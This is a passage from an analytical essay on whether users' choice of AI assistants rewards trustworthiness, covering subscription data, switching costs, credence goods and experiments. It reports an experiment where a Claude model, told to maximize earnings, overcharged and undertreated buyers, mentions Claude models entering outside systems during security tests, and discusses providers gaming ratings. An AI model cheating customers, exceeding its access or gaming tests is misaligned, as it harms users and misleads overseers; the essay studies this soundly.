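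The month-by-month figures that Faisal attributes to the card study show a similar pattern. Among first-time OpenAI subscribers, 77% were still paying after one month, 55% after six and about 45% after twelve. Nearly a quarter left in the first month, but about four in five of those who stayed six months stayed another six.

PNC also appears to count all AI services together. If so, its data would count a household that switches from ChatGPT to Claude without a gap as a continuing subscriber, while the card study would count it as a lost customer. People could be getting more attached to AI while remaining willing to change providers, as Egan and colleagues' model suggests.

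The upward trend in PNC's figures is also weaker evidence of growing loyalty than it looks. When a market is growing very fast, many subscribers are new, so the average run is short. Growth has since slowed from its peak, which would lengthen the average even if nobody became more loyal. The figures also aren't very stable. In February, PNC's *Consumer Health Check* (2026) put the average at 7.5 months, higher than its figure for March.

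I therefore take PNC's finding to show that a growing group of households has made AI a regular expense, not that users are stuck.

PNC's households may well include many that changed providers along the way.

### Market shares

ChatGPT's market share fell below 50% for the first time in June 2026, according to an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reported in *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (Hale, 2026). ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly active users, and Google's Gemini was gaining on it.

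A share like this depends heavily on what one counts. In the card study, about 83% of the people who paid for any of the four services in April 2026 were paying OpenAI, so a provider can have less than half of the market by one measure and dominate it by another. If the measure is users, a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini can count toward both, so ChatGPT could lose share without losing any users.

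Smaller providers can win paying customers quickly even when a competitor has an established lead. Card data from the research firm Consumer Edge show that consumer spending on Claude began rising sharply around the end of 2025 (The New Consumer, 2026). PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* cites Sensor Tower figures showing that Claude's average mobile revenue per US user rose from under $0.50 in September to $2.76 in May.

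### What keeps users in place

Some people keep a subscription only because they never get around to canceling it. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, measured this inertia by studying what happens when a bank replaces a customer's card, for example because the old one expired, and the customer has to actively renew each subscription. Cancellations were much higher in those months for all ten services in the study, and the economists estimate that inertia roughly doubles sellers' revenue on average. Some people who still pay for an assistant after a year have probably stopped caring about it, and they put no pressure on its provider.

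Stored memory is a barrier to switching that is more specific to assistants. An assistant that remembers a user's job, family and writing style gives better answers than one that starts from nothing, and the difference grows with use. The users who have stayed longest therefore have the most to lose by leaving. The memory is useful to them, but it also lets the provider behave worse without losing them.

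Bundling can also keep users with an assistant. Google includes Gemini on Android phones, and Microsoft builds Copilot into Word and Excel. Since early 2026, Google's Personal Intelligence feature has connected Gemini to a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). A rival assistant might be more honest, but it would need access to the same emails and photos to be as useful. Many people also get used to whatever assistant their employer provides (see "Companies that choose assistants for other people").

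Users can also become attached to a particular model, as the protests over OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o showed (see "Optimizing assistants for approval and engagement"). A more ordinary reason to prefer one model is its style. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) found that in blind comparisons of answers, people differed mainly in their taste for style, including tone, length and formatting. Models differ systematically in these respects, so someone who likes the way one model writes has a worse outside option than its rivals' test scores would suggest.

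Even developers, who can often change models by editing a line of code, don't always do so. *Demand for LLMs* examined OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection, and found that demand for existing models persisted even though switching seemed easy. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* suggests that testing a new model may be expensive, or that developers may have built their software around the old one. The old model may also suit some developers better, and usage data can't easily distinguish them from developers who stay because switching is hard.

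### Moving one's data

Nordqvist lists moving saved conversations, files and workflows among the burdens of changing assistants. Part of this is easy. ChatGPT and Claude both let users download their past conversations, and a user can ask an assistant to write out what it remembers about them, correct the list and paste it into another assistant. That takes a few minutes and needs no cooperation between the two companies.

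The rest is harder to move. A downloaded archive may hold thousands of conversations that a new assistant can't readily use, and it doesn't recreate connections to a mailbox or calendar. A user also can't be sure that the old assistant's list is complete.

European law helps to some extent. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to receive the personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable form, and to have it sent directly to another company where technically feasible. But regulators' guidance excludes what a company has inferred about a person. The right therefore probably covers facts that a user typed in but not a profile that the assistant worked out from years of conversation, which may be what the user would miss most. The receiving company also has no obligation to use the data.

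### What users switch for

The first premise, that users can leave an assistant, holds fairly well for paying consumers in the United States. Frequent switching shows that people can choose among assistants, but they may be choosing for reasons other than trustworthiness.

The timing of the switching suggests that much of it is about capability. Providers advertise new models mainly on what they can do, and customers move when the models come out. But a release can also change an assistant's price, tone and honesty, and card records don't include customers' reasons, so the timing isn't proof. Economists with card data see only that a customer left, whereas Bshary, watching parrotfish, could also see the bite that came before the departure. Researchers can use surveys to ask people for their reasons, as Zou (2026) did in June in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant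 Market* (see "Whether people pick the more trustworthy assistant").

Demand also depends on price. By Faisal's account of the card study, a 10% price increase would reduce demand by 46%. The economist Jason Furman, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026), argues that easy switching has forced companies to pass the gains from innovation on to users. His evidence is that free versions have become far more capable and that the standard subscription has stayed at $20 a month for three years while the product improved. Customers can see these benefits before they pay, and competition could deliver them in full without making assistants any more honest.

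Trustworthiness may count for more in future. Egan and colleagues note that the leading models have converged in capability, and Kawamura and Barclay's work on human partners suggests that people choose on whichever quality varies more. If assistants became equally capable but not equally honest, more users might choose between them on honesty. But they could just as well choose on price or style, which are easier to compare.

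Easy switching also strengthens selection for whatever users favor. In the earlier example with three assistants, selection raised average trustworthiness by 0.04. If users moved twice as readily, so that the growth factors became 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6, the gain would be 0.08. But if the least trustworthy assistant grew fastest, the same change would double the loss from 0.04 to 0.08.

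## What users can and cannot tell about an assistant

Paying users readily switch assistants, but switching rewards honesty only if users can tell which assistants are honest. A user can see within seconds how fast an assistant answers, but may never learn that it recommended the wrong insurance policy.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can judge a search good, such as a shirt, before paying, but can judge an experience good, such as wine, only by using it. A buyer can't judge a credence good even after using it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added this third category. Car repair is a standard example, because after a garage replaces a part, the owner can tell that the car runs but not whether the old part would have lasted.

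Economists use the term "credence good" in two senses, as *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) explains. In the first, buyers know how things turned out but not whether they needed what they bought, as with a car repair. In the second, they can't observe what they bought, as with tuna sold as dolphin-friendly. Assistants raise both problems. A person who pays extra for a provider's best model may not need it, and can't easily check that that model wrote the answer.

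An assistant's speed, price and tone are close to search qualities, because a free trial reveals them in minutes. Some errors also show up at once, such as code that won't run, but others take longer to surface. In September 2025 the British consumer organization Which? asked several assistants how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000. ISAs are tax-free savings accounts, and the actual allowance is £20,000. According to Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft's Copilot corrected the figure, and a saver who followed their advice could have broken the tax rules. The saver might not find out for months.

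Users never discover some of an assistant's errors. ChatGPT also told Which? that travel insurance was mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen countries, which is false for British residents traveling without a visa. Someone who bought a policy and had an uneventful trip would have no reason to doubt the advice. In another test, ChatGPT recommended a child car seat that carries a Which? safety alert because of poor crash-test results. Parents who bought it would learn of the problem only in a crash, so most never would. A recommendation biased toward one seller is at least as hard to detect, because the product may work well enough and the buyer never tries the better one.

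The same answer can be an experience good for one user and a credence good for another. A programmer can judge code that a beginner has to trust, and people tend to ask for advice on subjects they know little about. In a survey by Which?, 19% of people who search with AI said they often or always use it as a substitute for advice from a health professional. These people go without the professional who would be most likely to spot a mistake. Users can also misjudge what they observe, for example by mistaking agreement for quality (see "Sycophancy as a trait that users select").

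### The market for lemons

Buyers who can't judge the quality of individual goods have to go by the average. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that this can drive good products off the market.

Autor (2004), in *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, gives the example of a used-car market. A good car is worth $2,000 to a buyer and $1,600 to its owner, while a lemon is worth $1,000 to a buyer and $800 to its owner. Every sale could therefore leave both sides better off, but only the owners know which cars are lemons.

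If 40% of the cars are lemons, a car picked at random is worth 0.6 × $2,000 + 0.4 × $1,000 = $1,600 to a buyer, which is just enough to persuade the owners of good cars to sell. If the share of lemons rises to half, the average falls to $1,500, and the owners of good cars no longer sell. Buyers realize that any car still for sale must be a lemon, and the price drops to between $800 and $1,000.

Akerlof concluded that the harm from dishonesty goes beyond what cheated buyers lose. It includes all the honest business that no longer takes place.

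A provider that spends money to make its assistant more careful faces a similar problem. If users can't see the difference, they won't pay more for it than for a careless one, and they will give AI in general part of the credit for its good answers. Users can judge many of an assistant's qualities, so the market for assistants is unlikely to collapse like Autor's market for good cars. It is more likely that providers will compete hard on speed and coding skill and neglect whatever users can't see.

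Akerlof also assumed that sellers know what they are selling, but AI providers don't always know. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Ordinary users could not have discovered this conduct, and Anthropic found it only by searching its records.

Akerlof listed several institutions that reduce the problem. A guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. Licensing keeps out some incompetent practitioners. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by avoiding everything else sold under it. This is a commercial form of partner choice, and like other forms it works only if customers find out that what they bought was bad.

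### Choosing among good and bad AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, tested how people choose in such a market. They recruited 330 people online to make 30 decisions each, ten on each of three tasks. The tasks were to judge whether a photograph showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems.

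A good system was right 90% of the time and a lemon 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents.

The pool contained three, six or nine lemons, meaning bad systems. Participants knew that this number stayed the same throughout, but not what it was. Some saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. These high-scoring lemons imitate AI systems that do well on a test and badly elsewhere because of flaws in their training data. A final group of 30 people, whose pool had nine lemons and one good system, also saw a rating of data quality, which let them identify the good system with certainty.

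These settings determine how often a delegated decision should turn out right:

| What participants saw | 3 lemons | 6 lemons | 9 lemons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only, picking at random | 68% | 45% | 23% |
| Accuracy scores, picking a high scorer | 81% | 65% | 34% |
| Accuracy and data quality, picking the good system | not tested | not tested | 90% |

For someone who is right 55% of the time, delegating without any information is worthwhile only if there are three lemons. With accuracy scores, it is also worthwhile if there are six.

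Participants learned very little about the market, even though they found out after every decision whether it had been right. Those who saw only names overestimated the number of lemons when the pool contained three and underestimated it when the pool contained six or nine. Their estimates didn't improve significantly over time. Among people who saw names or accuracy scores, delegation fell from about 60% of decisions with three lemons to 48% with six and 33% with nine. They adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, since hardly anyone should have delegated with nine lemons.

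In one respect, the experiment made learning harder than it is in real life. The researchers replaced the pool after every decision, so participants could learn only how common lemons were and could not find a good system and stay with it. A person who uses the same assistant for a year can learn about that assistant. But participants got a prompt and reliable verdict on each answer, which real users rarely get.

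Accuracy scores changed which systems people picked, but not how often they delegated. With three lemons, participants who saw the scores earned 36 more coins per task than those who saw only names, and with six they earned 24 more. Each gain amounts to roughly one more right answer in ten. With nine lemons the gain was only 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance. A high score is less informative in that market because three of the four high-scoring systems are lemons.

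This result gives fairly good support to the argument that user choice rewards trustworthy AI. Even an incomplete label steered people away from bad systems, though it helped little when nearly every system was bad. But the systems in the experiment were fixed, so sellers could not respond by improving their products or by finding ways to score better without improving them.

Even people with full information, who could identify the system that was right nine times out of ten, delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. This lost them an average of 147 coins, nearly a fifth of what they could have expected from always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI, but they didn't test these explanations. Seeing nine bad systems may also have discouraged some participants from using the tenth. The group had only 30 people,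 so the exact figure is not very reliable, but the result shows that people can recognize a good system and still not use it.

### Expert sellers, human and artificial

The lemons in that experiment were merely incompetent. A seller of expert advice can also cheat, because only the seller knows what the customer needs. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) studied this problem in markets with human and AI sellers.

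Each market has four sellers and four buyers. A buyer has either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. The seller learns which it is at no cost. An expensive treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only a small problem. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer and an unsolved one is worth nothing, but the buyer pays either way. Buyers see every seller's prices for the two treatments before they choose to approach a seller or stay out and receive 1.6.

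A seller can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem (undertreatment), giving the expensive treatment for a small one (overtreatment), or charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one (overcharging). An AI service could similarly give a shallow answer to a hard legal question, run a long paid research job when one sentence would do, or bill for its best model while using a cheaper one.

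Suppose a seller charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. An honest seller makes a profit of 1 either way, and the buyer gains 7 if the problem is small and 3 if it is big, for an average of 5. A seller who always gives the cheap treatment but charges 7 makes a profit of 5. The buyer then gains 3 if the problem is small and loses 7 if it is big, for an average loss of 2.

Erlei compared three sets of market rules. With no rules, sellers can undertreat, overtreat or overcharge buyers. Under "verifiability", buyers can see which treatment they received, so sellers can't overcharge them. Under "liability", the seller must solve the problem, which prevents undertreatment but still allows overtreatment and overcharging.

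The AI seller was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models may behave differently. When Erlei instructed it to maximize the seller's earnings in a market without rules, it undertreated and overcharged at every opportunity. It also tended to cheat when given no goal. By comparison, about 30% of human sellers intended to cheat at least one of their four customers.

Instructions to care about fairness, or about the combined earnings of buyer and seller, made the AI mostly honest in the market without rules. But under liability, the AI that maximized combined earnings overcharged 92% of the time, because overcharging moves money from the buyer to the seller without changing the total.

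Human buyers seem to have recognized the risk of dealing with self-interested AI sellers. Without rules, 66% of buyers approached a seller when the sellers were human, but only 44% to 50% did when they were self-interested AIs. Total earnings reached 61% of the possible maximum with human sellers and about 38% with AI sellers. Under liability, more than three-quarters of buyers approached a seller in both markets, and total earnings in each reached about 84% of the maximum.

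In an earlier and larger experiment, Dulleck and colleagues showed how much liability matters by having 936 people trade under different combinations of rules. When buyers could choose among several sellers, prices fell and more people traded, but without liability sellers still frequently gave insufficient treatment, and the market as a whole was no more efficient. Letting buyers recognize sellers they had dealt with before also made little difference. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with experiments on experience goods by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran, in which reputation improved results and competition improved them further. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) presents a model of a competitive credence market that has no equilibrium without fraud.

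User choice could therefore make assistants faster and their code more dependable while doing little to improve advice that users can't check. Liability works so well in these experiments because it protects buyers who know nothing about the seller. But it is legal protection, not partner choice, and outside the laboratory someone still has to discover the harm and prove it.

### Why hidden goals cancel the gain

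In another experiment, Erlei let human sellers hand their pricing and treatment decisions to the AI and choose its goal. Most did, and a small majority of those chose a goal that took the customer's earnings into account. Some buyers could see each AI's goal, while others saw only the prices and whether an AI was making the decisions.

The market without rules reached 74% of maximum earnings when buyers could see the AIs' goals, but only 52% when they could not, which was no better than a market in which every AI was self-interested.

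The gain disappeared because buyers who couldn't see the AIs' goals chose by price. The self-interested AI charged 3 and 5 for the two treatments, while the AIs whose goal was fairness or combined earnings charged 4 and 8. With goals hidden, 53% of buyers chose a self-interested AI and 20% chose one that maximized combined earnings.

The self-interested AI charged a lower price but left its customers worse off than if they had stayed out of the market. It gave everyone the cheap treatment and charged 5 for it, so customers gained 5 or lost 5 with equal probability and broke even on average. Staying out would have earned them 1.6, and a seller that solved every problem would have left them with at least 2, even if it always charged 8. When buyers could see the AIs' goals, the share choosing a self-interested AI fell to 11%, and the share choosing one that maximized combined earnings rose to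 58%.

This is the lemons problem with cheating in place of bad cars. The considerate sellers offered a better deal, but buyers couldn't recognize them. Sellers also had a reason to keep buyers uninformed. In the market without rules, sellers' average earnings were highest, at 1.9 each, when the AI was always self-interested and buyers didn't know it.

Disclosure worked so well partly because it was true. Erlei showed buyers the AI's real instructions, which sellers had chosen without knowing that buyers might see them. In an ordinary market, every seller would claim to put the customer's interests first, and Erlei accepts that buyers would then learn nothing from such claims. A provider's published principles are useful to customers only as far as someone can check whether the assistant follows them, and checking takes money and effort (see "What formal models say about competition between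 AI providers").

### Do people use tests and ratings?

Honest sellers should in theory be eager to prove their quality. Autor imagines 100 male bullfrogs around a pond on a moonless night. Females prefer a deep croak and at first assume that a silent frog is average, so every frog with a deeper croak than average gains by croaking. The frogs still silent must then be below average, so the better ones among them gain by croaking too. This continues until only the frog with the highest-pitched croak has no reason to make a sound. The argument works because a frog can't fake a deep croak and because females draw the right conclusion from silence.

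Sellers in real markets often withhold information about their products without suffering a penalty. In a review of research on other markets, Erlei and colleagues report that makers of healthier foods tend to publish nutrition information voluntarily, while makers of less healthy foods often don't. Mandatory labels changed what people bought. Restaurant hygiene grades shifted customers toward cleaner restaurants and improved kitchen practices, and published ratings changed which health insurance plans people joined. These cases show that people will use a rating if it is prominent and easy to understand. But the reliability of an assistant's advice is harder to inspect than the cleanliness of a kitchen.

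In independent tests in September 2025, Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools, and its experts marked the answers. Perplexity, one of the less familiar tools, scored highest with 71%, followed by Google's AI Overviews with 70%, Gemini with 69%, Copilot with 68%, ChatGPT with 64% and Meta AI with 55%. The products have changed since, but the results are useful for comparison with what people believed about them at the time.

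Which? surveyed 4,189 British adults in the same month. *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools* reports that 47% had used ChatGPT to search for information, more than twice as many as had used any other assistant, although ChatGPT came second to last in the tests. The most common reason for choosing any of the tools was that it was free. Of ChatGPT's users, 46% said they chose it because it was well known, and 28% mentioned the quality of its results. Only about a fifth of Copilot and Meta AI users mentioned quality.

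Users' trust partly matched the test scores. Meta AI had the lowest score and was the least trusted, with 60% of its users trusting it a fair amount or a lot. The figure for ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot was between 70% and 72%, even though ChatGPT scored four or five points lower than the other two. People may notice large differences in quality but not small ones, or they may equally have been judging Meta by its reputation as a company. Four products are too few to tell.

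Users can also run small tests themselves. In the survey, 23% of people who searched with AI said they often or always checked the results against another AI tool. This helps when assistants make different mistakes. But ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the error about the savings allowance, and three tools misunderstood the same question about slow broadband. A user who compared these answers could have become more confident in a wrong one.

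Press coverage reaches people who would never look up a test. It can also expose things that no customer sees, such as misconduct inside a company's systems. But someone has to find the fault first, and often only the provider can. A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds gets critical headlines, while a rival that never looks gets none. Readers who don't notice that the rival has published nothing may end up preferring the rival's product. Any coverage also makes a product better known, which is already one of the main reasons people choose an assistant.

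A buyer can use safety ratings of whole companies to judge how seriously a provider takes catastrophic risks, but a company with excellent policies on dangerous weapons could still sell an assistant that gives poor pension advice. A customer who wants reliable answers needs different information from one who wants to support a responsible company.

### When providers improve only what is measured

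A rating helps users only if it applies to the product they use. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported errors by several chatbots, Google objected that the testers had used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel. Google said it tried the same claims on the Gemini website after hearing from Full Fact, and the website handled them correctly. Full Fact acknowledged that it can't tell which version people are using in apps or online. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a provider has fixed a general weakness, corrected only the reported answers, or had a better product all along.

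Rankings also depend on the subject, so a provider can truthfully advertise whichever result suits it. In the tests by Which?, Perplexity had the highest overall accuracy, but on money questions Gemini was the most accurate, at 67%, and Perplexity and ChatGPT tied for last at 58%.

The worst risk is that providers improve their scores without improving their products. Published "report cards" on doctors and hospitals affected patients' choices, but they also led some doctors and hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, which improves results without improving care.

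The experiment with ten AI systems can be extended to show how quickly this makes a label useless. Let *λ* be the share of lemons in the pool and *β* the share of lemons that get a high score. All good systems score high. The chance that a high-scoring system is good is then

(1 − *λ*) / ((1 − *λ*) + *λβ*).

With six lemons, a third of which score high, the chance that a high scorer is good is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 67%. People who delegate to a high scorer can expect to be right 65% of the time, compared with 55% if they work alone. If some lemons learn to pass the test without getting better at the job, so that two-thirds of all lemons score high, the chance that a high scorer is good falls to 50%. Delegated decisions are then right only 52.5% of the time, so people who still trust the label do slightly worse than if they had ignored the AI systems. If every lemon passes, the label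 no longer helps users distinguish good assistants from lemons.

Preparing for a test can help users. If a provider makes its pension advice more accurate because Which? asks about pensions, everyone who asks about pensions benefits. Preparation is harmful when it raises the score without improving the assistant, which is easiest if providers know the questions in advance or can recognize when a tester is asking them. Testers can make this harder by changing their questions, keeping them secret and using the same version of the product as the public. Even then, an assistant that has become accurate on every subject the testers cover may be no better on others, and users will have little way of knowing how far the improvement extends.

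## Whether people pick the more trustworthy assistant

Premise 3 is that users who can recognize a trustworthy assistant generally prefer it. The most favorable evidence comes from a laboratory game in which people chose between human partners and AI partners that gave more and kept their word.

### One selector, two candidates

In the standard trust game, one player can hand money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to give back. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) adds a choice of partner. In each round, a "selector" has 10 points and meets two candidates. The selector asks both the same question, reads their replies, and then either keeps the points or gives them to one candidate. That candidate receives 30 points and can return any number of them, while the other gets nothing. Investing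 leaves the selector better off only if the candidate returns more than 10 points, and the selector cannot enforce a promise.

The researchers ran three studies with 975 people, in groups of five selectors and ten candidates. In most groups, five of the candidates were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which were given the rules but no strategy. Everyone was anonymous, and the same three players never met twice. Selectors could therefore learn how generous humans or bots tended to be, but not how generous a particular candidate was.

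In the groups without bots, candidates returned 12.3 points on average, and selectors invested in 93% of rounds. Candidates made promises in about 60% of their replies and often broke them, especially in later rounds. Selectors believed the promises at first, then learned to discount them until their expectations roughly matched what candidates returned.

Bots were much better partners than humans. In the mixed groups of Study 1, they returned 19.1 points on average, while humans returned 11.4. Their returns also varied less and came closer to what they had promised. They were easy to recognize in principle, because their messages averaged 120 characters, compared with 48 for human messages.

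But selectors who didn't know which candidates were bots chose bots no more often than they chose humans. A selector who always picked the longer reply would have found the most profitable candidate in 76% of rounds. Even in the second half of the game, the actual selectors found that candidate in only 63% of rounds.

### Why labels mattered

Selectors in these groups expected about 13.7 points from bots and 12.8 from humans. They underestimated bots by more than five points and overestimated humans by more than one. Jiang and colleagues explain this with a learning model in which selectors update their expectations after each result, but may update them for the wrong kind of partner.

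Suppose a selector expects 13 points from everyone and moves a fifth of the way toward each new result. A bot returns 19 points and then a human returns 11. A selector who applies each result only to the type that produced it now expects 14.2 from bots and 12.6 from humans. A selector who applies both results to everyone expects about 13.6 from both types, and never gains a reason to prefer bots, however long the game lasts.

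In Study 2, the researchers told all participants that some candidates might be bots, and in half of the groups they marked each candidate with a human or bot icon. Study 3 repeated this with 18 rounds instead of 10. In the remaining rounds not shown here, selectors kept their points:

| | Chose a bot | Chose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, no labels, all rounds | 41% | 45% |
| Study 2, labels, first two rounds | 36% | 53% |
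| Study 2, labels, second half | 54% | 39% |
| Study 3, no labels, second half | 50% | 41% |

Labels hurt the bots at first. Selectors seem simply to have preferred dealing with a person, even though in the first two rounds they already expected bots to return slightly more than humans. But labels let selectors track the two types separately, and by the second half they preferred bots. They also learned to believe the bots' promises while still discounting those of humans.

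The longer game produced the same reversal in the labeled groups. Bots eventually overtook humans in the unlabeled groups too, so people can slowly learn the difference without labels. But as selectors in those groups lost interest in human candidates, they tended to keep their points rather than invest in bots more often.

Other experiments suggest that experience doesn't always overcome distrust of machines. Scientific American describes one in which a bot posing as a person was better than people at getting its partner to cooperate. The researchers hoped that people who knew it was a bot would come to trust it, but that didn't happen. Petrova (2026) reports in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* that people also became less trusting and cooperative when they knew an AI was making their partner's decisions. Jiang's selectors could compare two candidates side by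 side, which may have made the bots' advantage harder to ignore.

An assistant's brand name is a label of this kind. Someone who gets a wrong answer from Gemini knows which assistant gave it and can hold it against Google. The label works less well if the provider has replaced the model behind the name, or if a shop doesn't disclose whose model its chatbot runs on. Users can also generalize too far. Someone who concludes from one bad answer that "AI makes things up" may trust every assistant a little less, including accurate ones.

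### Limits of the game

Selectors had far better information than users of assistants do. After every round, they saw how much the chosen candidate returned and how much the rejected one would have returned.

Selectors in the game also had no reason to pass over the most trustworthy candidate, the one who returned the most, apart from any dislike of bots. Users of real assistants also weigh price, skill and flattery (see "Sycophancy as a trait that users select"). The experiment therefore shows that people come to prefer trustworthy partners when trustworthiness is visible and pays them directly, but it does not show how much they would give up for it.

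The bots also could not respond to the selectors' choices, because the researchers gave them no information about other rounds. In Price equation terms, selection moved points toward the better partners, but there was no tuning. The bots had no use for the points they kept, either. Five other language models given the same instructions wrote longer messages than people did, and four of them returned more points. A company that earned money from each point kept might train its bot to behave differently.

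Human candidates were free to adapt, and market theory predicts they would offer more as the bots drew selectors away. They instead offered less in the labeled groups of Study 2, which made up for being chosen less often. But their earnings fell in the second half of Study 3, which was longer.

Anonymity probably explains much of this. A generous human improved the reputation of humans in general but bore the loss alone, so each did better by leaving the generosity to others. A provider has a stronger incentive because its assistant carries its name and users can reward it individually.

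### Trust and use among real assistants

Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants from an online panel in June 2026 and weighted the results to match the age and education of AI users nationally. A person's main assistant is the one they use for most kinds of task.

| | Used in past month | Main assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 58% |
| Gemini | 77% | 25% |
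| Claude | 34% | 7% |
| Copilot | 35% | 4% |

The order was different for trust. Among people who had used and ranked both assistants in a pair, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, 66% trusted Claude more than Gemini, and 60% trusted ChatGPT more than Gemini.

These figures allow a rough test of premise 3. Of the 592 people in the comparison between Claude and ChatGPT, about 350 ranked Claude higher on trust. Only about 140 people in the whole survey used Claude as their main assistant. Even if all 140 were among the 350, about three in five of those who trusted Claude more would mainly use something else.

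They may have had good reasons, such as a free plan with higher limits or a feature Claude lacked, but trust clearly didn't decide their choice. Claude did best in coding, where it was the main assistant for 33% of users, close to ChatGPT's 39%. It was much less popular for companionship, where one might expect trust to matter more. Users can often check the results of coding, so Claude's success there may have more to do with visible quality than with trust.

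Zou discusses trust largely as confidence that a provider will handle sensitive information responsibly. A user could have that confidence in a company whose assistant often gets facts wrong. The rankings therefore measure people's trust in providers and don't show whether the assistants were trustworthy.

### Does using an assistant create trust?

Of Claude's users, 76% ranked it among their three most trusted platforms, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. This 35-point gap was the largest for any platform. ChatGPT's was 24 points, and 54% of its non-users ranked it in their top three. Zou interprets this to mean that Claude has to earn trust through use, while ChatGPT and Gemini also benefit from well-known names.

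If so, this would support the argument, because it would mean that people recognize a trustworthy assistant once they try it. But people are also more likely to try an assistant they already trust and to stop using one that disappoints them, which could produce the gap even if using Claude never changed anyone's opinion.

In Zou's figures, about 43% of the people who had heard of Claude had used it in the past month. Combined with the trust figures, this implies that about 56% of those who had heard of it ranked it in their top three for trust. If use had no effect on trust, self-selection could produce the gap only if 58% of the people who trusted Claude used it, compared with 23% of those who didn't. It is quite plausible that people are two and a half times as likely to use an assistant they trust as one they don't.

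The head-to-head rankings avoid part of this problem because they compare the opinions of people who know both assistants. But most people have used ChatGPT, so those who have also used Claude probably went looking for an alternative and may have liked what they had heard about it. Zou acknowledges that the survey can't separate the two explanations. A study could do so by randomly assigning people an assistant and asking about their trust before and after several months of use.

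### What users say they would pay for

Zou also asked each respondent to choose six times between two imaginary subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in price, whether people might read the user's conversations, whether the provider trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Comparing each feature's effect on these choices with the effect of a one-dollar price increase gives the feature's value in dollars.

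Users valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month, more than half the price of a standard $20 subscription, and at $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks. They valued avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46 (see "Advertisers as paying customers") and keeping conversations out of training at $2.97.

These choices were hypothetical, and people may be less willing to spend real money. Only 18% of respondents had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, although more than 80% said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant was trained on what they typed.

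Ignorance seems to explain more of this inaction than indifference does. People who knew their assistant's training policy used more privacy tools, such as temporary chats and history deletion, even after Zou accounted for how concerned they were. The imaginary plans, by contrast, listed every feature next to the price. Buyers could reward good conduct because they were told about it, as in Erlei's market with disclosed seller goals. The plans didn't differ in honesty or accuracy, so the experiment didn't measure what people would pay for those.

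### Leaving over a company's conduct

On Friday, February 27, 2026, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to loosen its safeguards on military use of Claude. The next day OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). Some social media users urged others to drop ChatGPT, and Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States that Saturday.

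*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. On that Saturday, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as on the day before, and one-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude's US downloads grew by 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday. Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions also rose, so some of the new users were paying.

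ChatGPT's use changed much less. Its daily US users fell by 13% on the Saturday, but they were only 2% below the previous week's level. ChatGPT's mobile audience was also 60 times as large as Claude's, so if 1% of it had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. A boycott can therefore help a small competitor a lot without doing much harm to the market leader.

The boycott campaign, QuitGPT, claimed 1.5 million participants in early March (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*) and 2.5 million soon afterwards. The larger figure includes people who only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of their boycott, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Even if all 2.5 million had left, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3% of its 900 million weekly users.

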